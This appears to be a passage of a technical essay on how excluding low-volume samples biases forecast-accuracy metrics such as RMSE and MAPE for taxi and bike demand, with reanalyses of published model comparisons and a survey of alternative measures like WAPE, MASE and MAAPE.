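For a pair of Manhattan regions with an average demand of 1.3 taxi trips, excluding actual values below 5 raises the RMSE-optimal forecast to 5.25, four times the true mean. Excluding only zeros has a similar effect at even lower volumes, raising the optimal forecast from 0.3 to 1.16. At a mean of 2, the optimal forecast rises only to 2.31.

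Demand that varies more than the Poisson distribution predicts extends the problem to busier regions, because more of their half-hours fall below the threshold. With a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, instead of the Poisson value of 4.5, the RMSE-optimal forecast would be about 22. (This assumes a negative binomial distribution, a common model for such counts.)

Dividing by the actual value makes MAPE favor low forecasts, while the threshold pushes the optimal forecast up. When the mean is 10, the threshold has the stronger effect and moves the optimal forecast from 9 to 11. On the scored half-hours, the expected APE is 24.9% for a forecast of 9, 16.5% for a forecast of 10 (the true mean), and 12.8% for a forecast of 11. When the mean is 15 or 20, the threshold removes too few half-hours to matter, and MAPE is still lowest for a forecast one request below the mean.

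### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch and colleagues study a more extreme kind of selection, in which people judge forecasters only by how well they predicted rare events such as financial crises. If no one checks the forecasts for ordinary years, always predicting a disaster becomes a good strategy. They call this the *forecaster's dilemma*, because an honest forecaster will look worse than one who exaggerates.

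They simulate 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part with twice the variance. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and forecasts it. The extremist also knows the predictable part but always adds 2.5 to it, and a third forecaster always predicts 0, the long-run average. The table gives the three forecasters' mean squared errors.

| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
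|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's error is ten times the perfect forecaster's over all outcomes, but it is the smallest of the three forecasters' errors on the largest 5% of outcomes. The same reversal occurs with MAE. These largest outcomes average about 2.1, but only a third of that was predictable, so the perfect forecaster's predictions for them average 0.7, which is 1.4 too low. The extremist's predictions average 3.2, which is only 1.1 too high.

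Dropping low values is the same operation with a lower cutoff, but it usually keeps far more of the data. With a threshold of 10 and a mean of 10, the evaluator discards 46% of the half-hours. Discarding the lowest 46% of outcomes in the simulation would give the perfect forecaster an expected squared error of 0.63 and the extremist 4.43. A forecaster who added only 0.49 would score 0.39, better than both. An ordinary exclusion threshold therefore still penalizes large exaggeration, but it rewards a moderate upward bias, which is much harder to notice.

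The problem also depends on how predictable the outcomes are. In further simulations with forecasts of whole distributions, Lerch and colleagues find that if most of the variation is predictable, the perfect forecaster still scores better than the extremist, even on the largest 5% of outcomes. This helps little with small counts, because so much of their variation is chance.

The same study compares four models' forecasts of American economic growth from 1985 to 2011. It measures errors by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends absolute error to forecasts of whole distributions. Over all quarters, a model whose coefficients and volatility change over time has a lower error than a simpler model with constant ones (0.329 against 0.359 for forecasts four quarters ahead). In the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth, the simpler model has the lower error (0.870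 against 0.970). It generally predicts a wider range of growth rates, which probably helped it in those quarters.

Selecting the quarters with the highest inflation makes all four models appear to predict inflation better four quarters ahead than in the current quarter, which is an even stranger result. These comparisons cover only about 11 quarters, so chance may also have contributed.

Holzmann and Klar (2017) warn, in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, that simply weighting a standard score by the outcome favours forecasts that put too much probability in the range of interest. They argue that if only one range of outcomes matters, a forecast that does well there is as useful as one that does well everywhere. By that argument, someone who cares only about busy half-hours might accept poor forecasts for quiet ones. But the scores they recommend still account for how often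 the outcome falls in the range that matters. An exclusion threshold ignores this frequency, so a model that predicts 12 requests every half-hour is never penalised for its errors in the quiet ones.

### Grouping by sales and by forecast

Selecting items by their actual value can also mislead someone checking a single model for bias. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, imagines a supermarket with about 10,000 items, each with Poisson sales, and a forecast that gives the true mean for every item. These forecasts are *calibrated*, which means items with a forecast of 5 sell 5 on average, and likewise for every other forecast value. Yet they look biased if the evaluator groups the items by how many they sold. Every item that sold nothing was over-forecast, because every true mean is above zero. Items with very high sales mostly sold more than their true mean by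 chance, so their forecasts look too low.

Blue Yonder's *You should not always have known better* shows the effect for daily T-shirt sales. The first pair of columns groups the days by actual sales (0–2, 3–10 and more than 10), and the second pair by forecast.

| Group | Mean sales, by actual | Mean forecast, by actual | Mean sales, by forecast | Mean forecast, by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
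| Slow | 0.80 | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.27 |
| Medium | 5.12 | 4.60 | 5.25 | 5.23 |
| Fast | 13.88 | 11.04 | 12.86 | 12.95 |

The forecasts seem 71% too high on slow days and 20% too low on fast ones when days are grouped by actual sales, but they show almost no bias when days are grouped by forecast. Each forecast group includes days when sales were high by chance and days when they were low by chance, and these roughly cancel out. A real tendency to over-forecast slow days would still be visible.

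An exclusion threshold keeps only the items with high actual values. Suppose that the true means in Tichy's supermarket follow an exponential distribution with an average of 4, so that most items sell slowly and a few sell fast. By Bayes' rule, items that sold s pieces have an average forecast of 0.8 × (s + 1), which is 0.8 for items that sold none and 8.8 for items that sold 10. If the threshold excludes items that sold fewer than 10, the remaining items sold 14 on average, but their forecasts average 12. An evaluator might wrongly conclude that a perfectly calibrated model forecasts 14% too low, and raise every forecast.

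The size of this apparent bias depends on which mean values are common in the data. Tichy points out that ten sales would probably be the best day in a decade for a small dealer in luxury cars, but a disappointing day for orange juice in a supermarket. The forecast was probably too low in the first case and too high in the second, even if both forecasters knew their business perfectly. So no standard correction would work for every data set.

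### Rules that a forecaster can exploit

Grouping samples by forecast is a sound way to check one model for bias. Selecting samples by forecast is riskier when comparing two models, because each model's forecasts can then affect which samples are used in the comparison.

Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, illustrates this with two imaginary systems that forecast hourly rainfall. System A is cheaper to run, and System B sees A's forecast before issuing its own. They perform about equally well overall, but B's developers say that it is better at predicting heavy rain. The weather agency will shut B down unless it has a significantly lower squared error than A on heavy-rain hours over the next year. Taggart considers four rules for choosing those hours and finds B's best strategy for each:

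| Hours scored | B's best strategy |
|---|---|
| Observed rain of at least 20 mm | Forecast the mean of only those outcomes that reach 20 mm |
| Either forecast at least 20 mm | Forecast 20 mm if that should beat A, and otherwise the true mean |
| Either forecast or observed rain at least 20 mm | Forecast 20 mm if that should beat A, and otherwise 19.9 mm |
| A's forecast at least 20 mm | Forecast the true mean |

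Selecting by observed rain is equivalent to applying the usual threshold to taxi requests. B should forecast at least 20 mm even for an hour that will almost certainly be dry, because the agency will look at the forecast only if heavy rain falls.

If the agency selects hours by either forecast, B can use its own forecast to include hours it expects to win and leave out hours it expects to lose. Suppose A forecasts 2 mm and B expects 12 mm. If B forecasts 12 mm, the hour does not count. If B forecasts 20 mm, the hour counts, and B expects to win because 20 is closer to 12 than 2 is. If B expects only 5 mm, it would probably lose with a forecast of 20 mm, so it forecasts 5 mm and the hour does not count.

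Adding observed rain to this rule, as an agency might do to catch storms that both systems missed, makes B's forecasts worse. B should now replace its forecast of 5 mm with 19.9 mm. The hour will still not count unless at least 20 mm falls, in which case 19.9 mm will be much closer than 5 mm. (When the true mean or A's forecast already reaches 20 mm, the hour counts anyway, and under both of these rules B should forecast the true mean.)

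When the agency selects hours by A's forecast alone, B's developers have no reason to distort their forecasts, because they cannot affect which hours count. But A's developers can keep every hour out of the evaluation by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm. (Taggart's formula for this strategy takes the larger of 19.9 and A's mean, but it should take the smaller.) Taggart proposes a score that covers every hour and puts more emphasis on heavy rain.

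### Models that run high by accident

B's strategies require developers who know the rule and are willing to issue forecasts they do not believe. Nothing in the taxi papers suggests anyone did this. But a model that happens to forecast too high gains the same advantage, and the evaluator may choose it in good faith.

A model can learn to forecast too high if researchers drop low-demand samples from the training data as well as from the test data, as Yao and colleagues may have done. If the model minimizes squared error, it learns the mean of only the outcomes that reach the threshold. In a region with a mean of 10 and a threshold of 10, it would forecast 12.3. A model trained on all the data would forecast 10 and score worse on the test, although it would be better for a dispatcher.

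Human forecasters can also benefit by accident. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang found in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. They supported this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts from a *Wall Street Journal* survey. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions, a few of which come true.

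In weather forecasting, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) criticize two earlier model comparisons in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* for scoring only cases in which extreme weather occurred. One found that AI models underestimate record temperatures more than the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. When Biegert and colleagues gave all the models the same statistical adjustment and included the cases without extremes, AI models did best in most settings.

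Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. AI models that minimize squared error forecast the average of the possible temperatures, while the Centre's high-resolution model simulates one possible course of the weather. For more than 80% of observed heat records, that single simulation forecast a higher temperature than the average of the Centre's 50-simulation ensemble. It therefore had a much lower RMSE on records than the ensemble average, although it was not a better forecast in general.

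*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compares the Centre's ensemble with Google's WeatherNext 2, an AI model that also produces an ensemble, on two-day-ahead forecasts of temperatures far above the previous local record. WeatherNext 2's error is 61% lower over all cases, but 18% higher over only the cases where such heat occurred. The Centre's ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, and an evaluation limited to the cases where it occurred does not count the false alarms.

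Only 28 cases had such extreme heat, and the two scores also cover different parts of the forecast distribution, so selection may not explain the whole reversal. Selection also doesn't always change which models score better. When Wessel and colleagues compared ensemble averages on observed records alone, the AI models still had the lower RMSE, at 1.4–2.9°C against 2.8–4.1°C.

A model that forecasts too high everywhere may also lose more in busy regions than it gains near the threshold. Forecasting 20% too high in a region with a mean of 200 adds 1,600 to the expected squared error of each half-hour. With a threshold of 10, offsetting this increase would take more than 500 regions with a mean of 10. The accidental advantage in RMSE is greatest when most of the scored samples are close to the threshold, or when the model over-forecasts only in quiet regions.

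### Why selection by prior volume is safe

Suppose that an evaluator instead scores only regions that averaged at least 10 requests per half-hour in the training data. This selection is fixed before the model forecasts tonight's requests. A region that meets the threshold counts whether 3 requests arrive tonight or 20, so the selection does not change which forecast is optimal.

Blue Yonder's general rule is that evaluators may filter by anything known at the time of the forecast. Past demand also has an advantage over the forecasts in Taggart's example, because neither competitor can change it. Selecting by past demand therefore prevents deliberate exploitation and removes the accidental advantage of a model that tends to forecast too high.

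Fixing the threshold in advance does not remove this bias. If Yao and colleagues had announced their threshold of 10 in advance, it would still have removed samples according to their actual values. Wessel and colleagues also set their temperature thresholds in advance, using data from 1979 to 2017, but their main scores include the cases in which the temperature stayed below the threshold.

The average used to select regions should come from before the test period. An evaluator who selects regions by their average during the test week is still selecting by the actual values, although averaging 336 half-hours makes the effect much smaller. If a region with a mean of 10 passes a threshold of 10 this way, the RMSE-optimal forecast is about 10.14, compared with 12.3 when the evaluator filters individual half-hours.

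Some regions will pass a threshold on prior volume only because they had an unusually busy training period, and their demand will tend to fall afterwards. This regression to the mean does not make the comparison unfair. A model that extrapolates from the busy period will forecast too high, and its errors will count because the quieter half-hours remain in the test.

Selection by prior volume does not remove MAPE's bias towards low forecasts, though. In a region with a mean of 10, a forecast of 9 would again get a better MAPE than a forecast of 10, and the evaluator would still need a rule for the occasional half-hour with no requests.

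## How exclusion changes comparisons between methods

In the five-sample example, model A's MAPE is nearly three times model B's. If the evaluator scores only the samples with actual values of 10 or more, A's MAPE is less than half of B's.

| Actuals scored | MAPE of A | MAPE of B | RMSE of A | RMSE of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (MAPE skips the zero) | 32.5% | 11.25% | 4.69 | 9.35 |
| 3 or more | 10% | 15% | 5.92 | 12.07 |
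| 10 or more | 5% | 12.5% | 7.21 | 14.76 |

The MAPE ranking reverses once the threshold excludes the region with two requests, which contributes 77% of A's summed APE. A has the lower RMSE throughout. With a threshold of 10, A's RMSE rises by a factor of 1.54 and B's by 1.58, although the forecasts are unchanged. The scores rise because the evaluator divides almost the same total squared error by two samples instead of five. If the three excluded samples had no errors, both scores would rise by a factor of √(5/2), or about 1.58.

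A threshold can also hide a difference between models. In the city with 90 quiet regions and 10 busy ones, model D forecasts 3 requests instead of 2 in every quiet region. A threshold of 10 excludes almost all of those regions' half-hours, so D has the same RMSE (14.1) and MAPE (5.7%) as a model that forecasts the true mean everywhere. Model E, which forecasts 210 instead of 200 in the busy regions, has a much lower MAPE than D without the threshold but a higher one with it.

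### Thirteen taxi models at three thresholds

Shen and colleagues scored the same forecasts of hourly taxi requests in New York at exclusion thresholds of 0, 3 and 5. They introduced BGARN, a neural network that adjusts a simple baseline forecast, and compared it with four variants of itself, four earlier networks and four simple methods. Their MAPE divides each error by y + 1. The table gives the MAPE of five of the thirteen models for requests per region.

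| Model | Threshold 0 | Threshold 3 | Threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAp (average of the same hour on past days) | 41.9% | 38.7% | 36.9% |
| AR (weighted sum of past values) | 56.0% | 41.1% | 36.4% |
| BGARN | 39.8% | 32.4% | 29.4% |
| BGARN, weighted-sum variant | 46.2% | 31.6% | 29.2% |
| Gallat | 63.4% | 89.4% | 93.1% |

HAp has a much lower MAPE than AR at threshold 0 but a slightly higher one at threshold 5. BGARN, which multiplies the baseline forecast by the network's output, is clearly better at threshold 0 than the variant that takes a weighted sum of the two, but slightly worse at thresholds 3 and 5.

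Gallat, an earlier network, is the only one of the thirteen whose MAPE rises with the threshold. Shen and colleagues explain that its training stalled when its output reached 1, the maximum of the function in its last layer. Under their formula, a forecast of 1 has an error of 33% when the actual value is 2, 82% when it is 10 and 98% when it is 100. Raising the threshold therefore removes the samples on which Gallat has its lowest percentage errors.

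### What the RMSE scores reveal about the removed samples

Shen and colleagues do not report how many samples each threshold removed, but their RMSE scores make it possible to calculate this. If a threshold removes a share d of the samples, and those samples hold a share s of a model's total squared error, the model's RMSE rises by the factor

√( (1 − s) / (1 − d) )

For all thirteen models, RMSE is 1.32 times as high at threshold 3 as at threshold 0, and 1.42 times at threshold 5. The share d is the same for every model, so s must be nearly the same too. For Gallat, s must be almost zero. Its forecasts lie between 0 and 1, so they miss an actual of 3 or less by at most 3, a squared error of at most 9, while its average squared error over all samples is about 806,000. The other models' factors are so close to Gallat's that the removed samples can hold at most about 0.1% of their squared error.

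With s close to zero, the factors imply that the threshold of 3 removed about 43% of the samples and the threshold of 5 about 50%. (This assumes that each RMSE pools all the samples at its threshold.) Knowing d also makes it possible to work out each model's scores on the samples that the threshold of 3 removed:

| Model | MAPE, removed | MAPE, kept | MAE, removed | MAE, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
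| HAp | 46% | 39% | 1.2 | 92 |
| AR | 76% | 41% | 1.9 | 64 |
| BGARN | 50% | 32% | 1.3 | 46 |
| BGARN, weighted-sum variant | 65% | 32% | 1.6 | 55 |
| Gallat | 29% | 89% | 0.8 | 461 |

HAp's forecasts are closer to the actual counts than AR's by an average of 0.7 requests on the removed samples, while AR's are closer by 28 requests on the others. The 0.7-request advantage accounts for most of HAp's lead in MAPE at threshold 0. Gallat has the lowest MAPE of all thirteen models on the removed samples because 1 is a good guess for a very small count.

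Thirteen models form 78 pairs. The next table shows how many of these pairs change order between threshold 0 and threshold 5, for requests per region and for requests from one region to another.

| Forecasts | RMSE | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per region | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Per pair of regions | 0 | 1 | 11 |

A threshold on this data therefore almost never changes which model is best by RMSE or MAE, but it strongly affects which is best by MAPE. It can also affect conclusions about a model's design. Shen and colleagues write that, on regional demand, the variant that adds the network's output to the baseline performs worse than the one with no baseline. That is true by MAPE at thresholds 3 and 5, but the adding variant is better by MAPE at threshold 0, and by RMSE and MAE at every threshold.

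### Zeros and the volume of demand removed

Even the scores at threshold 0 probably leave out regions without requests. *Revisiting Spatial-Temporal Similarity* (2018), which introduced the network STDN, counts 22.3 million New York taxi trips in 60 days of early 2015. That is about 15,500 an hour, or an average of 43 in each of 361 regions. Shen and colleagues used data from early 2016, when demand was presumably similar. A model that always forecasts about 1 should then have an MAE of about 42 over all regions and hours, but Gallat's is 263. HAp's MAE of 53 is also higher than the 43 or so that forecasting zero everywhere would give. Most likely, only about one region-hour in six had any requests and the scores exclude the rest. The threshold of 5 would then keep only about 8% of all region-hours.

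These few samples contain nearly all of the demand. If Gallat's forecasts are all close to 1, the average actual is about one request above its MAE, so we can estimate the volume at each threshold. For single regions, the threshold of 5 removes half of the non-zero samples but only about 0.4% of the requests. For pairs of regions, it removes about 74% of the non-zero samples and 6–10% of the requests. A company that cares only about total demand loses little by ignoring the quiet regions, but it might not want to ignore the quiet pairs, which account for up to a tenth of its trips.

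### Reversals in Beijing and Shanghai

The thresholds of 0, 3 and 5 come from *Passenger Mobility Prediction via Representation Learning for Dynamic Directed and Weighted Graph* (2021), which introduced Gallat and reports that Didi used them to evaluate its own demand forecasts. The paper divides Beijing and Shanghai into 400 regions each and scores hourly forecasts with the same y + 1 formula.

| Regional demand, MAPE | Threshold 0 | Threshold 3 | Threshold 5 |
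|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, historical average | 413% | 377% | 371% |
| Beijing, GCRN | 1,011% | 415% | 311% |
| Shanghai, historical average | 371% | 340% | 337% |
| Shanghai, GCRN | 817% | 331% | 250% |
| Shanghai, Gallat | 69% | 41% | 38% |
| Shanghai, Gallat with a simpler final layer | 94% | 42% | 36% |

The paper concludes that GCRN, a neural network, predicts regional demand worse than the historical average. But GCRN has the lower MAPE in both cities at threshold 5, and a much lower MAE at every threshold. In Beijing at threshold 0, for example, its MAE is 127, against 513 for the historical average.

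The last two rows come from a test of whether Gallat's final layer improves the forecasts. The full model has lower MAPE and MAE at thresholds 0 and 3, but the simpler version does better on both at threshold 5, where its MAE is 27.2, compared with 29.2 for the full model. A researcher who used only threshold 5 might have removed the layer.

Gallat's MAE in these two cities is between 18 and 29 requests, so the original model could forecast more than 1 request. Gallat's poor results in New York may come from how Shen and colleagues rebuilt or trained it.

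### A selection that left the ranking unchanged

Excluding data does not always change a ranking. Liu, Qiu and colleagues scored nine methods on all 75 regions of Manhattan and on the 20 busiest, using MAPE and RMSE for both regional demand and trips between regions. On each of these four scores, the methods rank in the same order on both sets of regions, except that two regression methods tie in one case.

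A threshold of 5 was applied before the 20 regions were selected, so the smallest actuals could not affect MAPE in either comparison. Most of the reversals in New York appear when a threshold removes such small values. The methods compared in Manhattan also differ widely in accuracy, with MAPEs for regional demand between 18% and 48%.

If the threshold removed few regional samples, the published scores imply that the 55 regions outside the top 20 account for between 15% and 28% of the squared error, depending on the method. Exclusion can therefore be relied on to preserve RMSE rankings only when the excluded samples contribute very little squared error, as in New York. Two models that differed mainly in the quieter regions of Manhattan could have swapped ranks.

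### Why published scores are hard to compare

Changing the exclusion threshold can change one model's MAPE by more than the difference between two models. BGARN's MAPE falls by 10 percentage points between thresholds 0 and 5, while its lead over GCRN, the best of the earlier networks at both thresholds, is 3 to 5 points at any one threshold. A new model with a MAPE of 32% at threshold 3 would be no better than BGARN at that threshold, even though BGARN's published MAPE at threshold 0 is 40%. Thresholds can also vary within a paper. *PDFormer* (2023) excludes traffic flows below 10 on most of its grid data, but only those below 5 on Chicago bicycle data, because the flows there are lower.

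In the paper that introduced Gallat, evaluation covers records "above" each threshold, while Shen and colleagues describe removing those "below" it. At threshold 3, the first rule excludes an actual value of 3 and the second keeps it. The difference is much larger at threshold 0, where the first rule excludes every zero and the second excludes nothing, because counts are never negative.

Many models predict demand on a transformed scale, and filtering on that scale excludes different samples than filtering on request counts. Lee and colleagues report that demand in their New York taxi data has a mean of 38.8 and a standard deviation of 107.7. A common transformation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so zero requests becomes −0.36 and a transformed value of 0 means 38.8 requests. Excluding transformed values equal to 0 would therefore remove no samples, since no half-hour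 has exactly 38.8 requests, while a threshold of 0 would exclude every half-hour with 38 requests or fewer.

Transforming the data also changes the errors. *Exploring Progress in Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2023) shows that models with seemingly low MAE and MSE on transformed data can have high MAPE and WAPE in the original units. *BITS* (2026), a benchmark for irregularly spaced data, warns that squared errors are hard to compare across papers because the papers use different transformations. It adds that they also use different lengths of past data and forecast periods.

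The share of samples that a threshold excludes depends on region size and interval length. If demand is Poisson and samples below 10 are excluded, dividing a region with a mean of 20 into four equal parts lowers the share of samples kept from 99.5% to 3.2%. Gallat's regions in Beijing are each about 14 times the area of the Guangzhou squares used by Yao and colleagues, and its intervals are twice as long. At a density that averages 10 requests per half-hour in a Guangzhou square, a Beijing region would average about 280 requests per hour, far above any of Gallat's thresholds.

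Readers cannot always tell how large the regions are. *Revisiting Spatial-Temporal Similarity* and Lee and colleagues both divide New York into a 10 × 20 grid and use taxi data from the same dates, but *Revisiting Spatial-Temporal Similarity* reports squares about 1 km wide, while Lee and colleagues report about 700 metres. If both were correct, the larger squares would have about twice the area.

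The RMSE and MAPE that Lee and colleagues report for STDN and several other models on the New York data match those in *Revisiting Spatial-Temporal Similarity* to the last digit, so Lee and colleagues almost certainly copied them. But the earlier paper keeps samples with exactly 10 requests, while Lee and colleagues exclude those samples when scoring their own model, TGNet.

That one value could matter in a close comparison, such as the one between TGNet and STDN on the bicycle data. Suppose that samples with exactly 10 rentals would make up 3% of the total, and that TGNet has an RMSE of 4 and a MAPE of 30% on them. Including them would lower TGNet's RMSE from 8.84 to 8.73 and raise its MAPE from 21.92% to 22.16%. Its tiny lead in RMSE and its small deficit in MAPE would both become much larger.

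Copying can also introduce simpler errors. Lee and colleagues give ARIMA a MAPE of 28.51% on the taxi data and 27.82% on the bicycle data, but the earlier paper's figures are 22.21% and 26.35%. The two incorrect numbers appear in neighbouring rows of the earlier table, where 28.51 is the RMSE of linear regression and 27.82% is the MAPE of a historical average. ARIMA ranks last in Lee and colleagues' comparison with either set of figures, but correcting the taxi figure would move it further from ARIMA's MAPE in *UniST-Pred*.

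A weak baseline can make a new model look better even when every number is copied correctly. *Do operators need deep learning to forecast shared-bike demand around metro stations?* rebuilt an earlier study's hourly data for Shanghai and tested a simple rule that repeats a past value from the same point in the cycle. The rule had a WAPE of 26.1%, lower than the 30.8% published for the earlier study's neural network. The paper concludes that the network's advantage came partly from weak baselines.

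*Dynamic Graph Convolutional Recurrent Network for Traffic Prediction* (2021) offers an open benchmark for researchers who want to rerun competing models on the same samples. The benchmark excludes missing values from both training and test scores.

### What evaluators should disclose

An evaluator who excludes samples should state the exact rule, including what happens to a value equal to the threshold. A formula is the safest way to do this. *GAS-PFN* (2026), which introduces a traffic forecasting model, defines the scored set by listing every condition a sample must meet, including a nonzero actual value. It specifies that the comparison with zero is exact and uses the original units, and that the rule applies to both MAE and MSE. *A Grid-Based Framework for E-Scooter Demand Representation and Temporal Input Design* includes its fixed map of active cells in the MAE formula, so readers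 can see that the selection does not depend on the actual value.

The evaluator should also report the share of samples and the share of total volume that the rule removes, because the two can differ greatly. In New York, a threshold of 5 appears to remove half of the non-zero regional samples but less than 1% of the requests. In a city with more even demand, dropping half of the samples could remove a large part of the volume. Liu, Qiu and colleagues partly meet this standard by reporting the share of Manhattan's taxi demand that comes from their 20 busiest regions. The share of samples should count zeros, so that readers don't mistake half of the non-zero samples for half of all samples.

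Scores at several thresholds show whether the ranking depends on the cutoff. They should include the lowest threshold at which the measure is defined, which is 1 for ordinary MAPE on counts. If the evaluator also gives the share removed, d, readers can calculate the MAPE of the removed samples:

MAPE of removed samples = (MAPE before − (1 − d) × MAPE after) / d

In the five-sample example, raising the threshold from 1 to 10 removes half of the non-zero samples and lowers A's MAPE from 32.5% to 5%. A's MAPE on the removed samples is therefore (32.5 − 2.5)/0.5 = 60%, the average of 100% and 20%. The same calculation gives 10% for B.

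Publishing the average actual value of the scored samples would help others check whether they have selected the same samples. Readers can calculate this average by dividing MAE by WAPE, if both scores cover the same samples. The Shanghai study checked its rebuilt data this way. The published scores implied averages of 7.6, 15.1 and 30.2 trips per station for intervals of 15, 30 and 60 minutes, and the rebuilt data averaged 7.3, 14.5 and 29.1. A difference of about 4% does not prove that the samples are identical, but a different threshold would probably have produced a much larger difference.

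## Measures and reporting rules that keep low-volume samples

An evaluator who wants to score every sample can replace MAPE with one of the many proposed measures that are still defined when the actual is zero. These measures differ in which forecast scores best, how they behave near zero, and how much a busy region counts relative to a quiet one.

### WAPE

WAPE divides the total absolute error by the total of the actuals:

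WAPE = Σ |y − f| / Σ y

In the five-sample example, model A's absolute errors add up to 16 requests and the actuals to 247, so A's WAPE is 6.5%. B's is 10.9%. WAPE can include samples with zero actuals and is undefined only if every actual is zero. For non-zero actuals, it equals the average of the APEs weighted by the actuals. This weighting cancels the 1/y factor that lets small actuals dominate MAPE.

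Forecasting the median minimizes expected WAPE, as it does expected MAE. A model that always forecasts zero has a WAPE of 100%. In a region where demand follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.3, the median is zero, and forecasting the true mean gives an expected absolute error of 148% of mean demand.

Pooled WAPE also reveals little about errors on low-volume series. If a model misses by 100 requests out of 1,000 in one region and by 8 out of 10 in another, the pooled WAPE is 10.7%, but the average of the two regional WAPEs is 45%.

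### Scaled errors

Scaled errors compare a model's error on a series with the past error of a naive forecast on the same series. The naive forecast repeats the value from m periods earlier, where m = 1 means the previous period and m = 48 means the same half-hour yesterday. The mean absolute scaled error is

MASE = (test-period average of |y − f|) / (past average of |y_t − y_(t−m)|)

and the root mean squared scaled error is

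RMSSE = √( (test-period average of (y − f)²) / (past average of (y_t − y_(t−m))²) )

Evaluators usually calculate one of these for each series and then average over the series. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* introduced MASE and proposed scaled errors as the standard measure. It compared measures on three example series, including the lubricant sales, which contain exact zeros, and only MASE avoided infinite or undefined values on all three. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, adds that MASE suits the standard statistical test of whether two methods are equally accurate, while various other measures lack the mathematical properties the test needs.

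MASE favors forecasts of each series' median, so like WAPE, it favors forecasts of zero. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) uses RMSSE to avoid this, since sales of single products are often intermittent. The paper says that percentage errors also favor the median, but they favor the reweighted median. RMSSE favors the mean if the test period is long. If the test period contains only one value, the square root cancels the square, and RMSSE favors the median, as MASE does.

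MAE and RMSSE can disagree on real data. *Are Gradient Boosting Models Suitable for Intermittent Demand Forecasting?* (2026) finds that CatBoost, a machine-learning method, has a small MAE but a high RMSSE, and attributes this to occasional large errors. Forecasts closer to the median than to the mean could produce the same pattern.

Scaling gives quiet and busy series similar influence. In the city with 90 quiet regions and ten busy ones, model D forecasts 3 instead of 2 in the quiet regions, and model E forecasts 210 instead of 200 in the busy ones. Either mistake raises an affected region's expected squared error by half, from 2 to 3 or from 200 to 300, and its RMSSE from 0.71 to 0.87. Averaged over all regions, RMSSE is 0.85 for D and 0.72 for E, because D's mistake affects nine times as many. Their WAPEs are almost equal, at 11.1% and 10.9%.

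The denominator is the weak point of both measures. Suppose an air force ordered only one unit of a spare part in the past 60 months. The naive forecast missed by one unit twice in 59 comparisons, for an average error of 0.034. If the air force orders one more unit in the next year, a forecast of zero has an MAE of 0.083 and a MASE of 2.5, which could outweigh several ordinary series in the average. If it had never ordered the part before, MASE would be undefined because its denominator would be zero.

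Short histories also make the denominator imprecise. In *Foundation or Formula?*, series with 24 monthly values have only 12 seasonal differences. For one simulated process, the denominator's standard deviation across series was 33% of its mean with 24 values and 9% with 200. For another, it was 34–44% at every length. This imprecision has much less effect on the ratio of two methods' errors on the same series, because both errors have the same denominator.

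A model can have a MASE above 1 without being worse than the naive forecast, because the numerator may come from forecasts a year ahead while the denominator usually comes from forecasts one step ahead. The denominator can also differ between papers. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) divides by changes from one period to the next, while *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* uses a seasonal naive forecast.

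Davydenko and Fildes object to the averaging itself. If a method halves the benchmark's error on one series and doubles it on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their ordinary average is 1.25, which makes the benchmark look better, but their geometric mean is 1. Davydenko and Fildes therefore calculate the ratio of the method's MAE to the benchmark's for each series, r_i, and weight it by the number of test periods, h_i:

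average relative MAE = exp( Σ h_i × ln r_i / Σ h_i )

The geometric mean works poorly on very sparse series. A pair of regions with a mean of 0.08 trips an hour has no trips on about 15% of days. On such a day, a forecast of zero has an MAE of zero, and that one day makes the geometric mean zero, however large the model's errors are elsewhere.

### Logarithms and angles

The log ratio proposed by Tofallis is

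ln(f / y)

with the squares of these values averaged over samples. It rewards the geometric mean and is undefined at zero.

Adding 1 to both numbers, as in ln((f + 1)/(y + 1)), solves that problem but still rewards low forecasts. For Poisson demand with a mean of 2, the optimal forecast is 1.66, and with a mean of 0.3 it is 0.22. In a region with a mean of 200, the optimal forecast is only about half a request below the mean.

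Kim and Kim (2016), in *A new metric of absolute percentage error for intermittent demand forecasts*, keep the percentage error but limit its size. They picture a right-angled triangle with one side equal to the actual and the other to the absolute error. APE is the slope of the third side, and their measure uses its angle:

MAAPE = (1/n) × Σ arctan(|y − f| / y)

MAAPE, or mean arctangent absolute percentage error, averages the arctangent of each absolute percentage error. The arctangent, in radians, never exceeds π/2, or 1.57, so a single tiny actual can't determine the average. It reaches that limit when the actual is zero and the forecast is not. NumXL's *MAAPE Mean Arctangent Absolute Percentage Error*, a software help page, notes that the measure is still undefined when the actual and the forecast are both zero, which is common in intermittent series.

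If the evaluator counts a zero forecast as correct when demand is zero, MAAPE favours zero forecasts even more than MAE does. A zero forecast has an error of π/4 whenever there is any demand, while a positive forecast has an error of π/2 whenever there is none. For Poisson demand with a mean of 1, always forecasting zero gives an expected error of 0.50, compared with 0.71 for always forecasting 1. At a mean of 2, the optimal forecast is 1, the same as under MAPE. Because the error is capped at π/2, forecasts of 1 and 50 also get the same score when nobody requests a taxi.

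### Poisson deviance

Poisson deviance measures how much less probable the actual is under a Poisson distribution with the forecast as its mean than under one with the actual as its mean:

deviance = (2/n) × Σ ( y × ln(y/f) − y + f )

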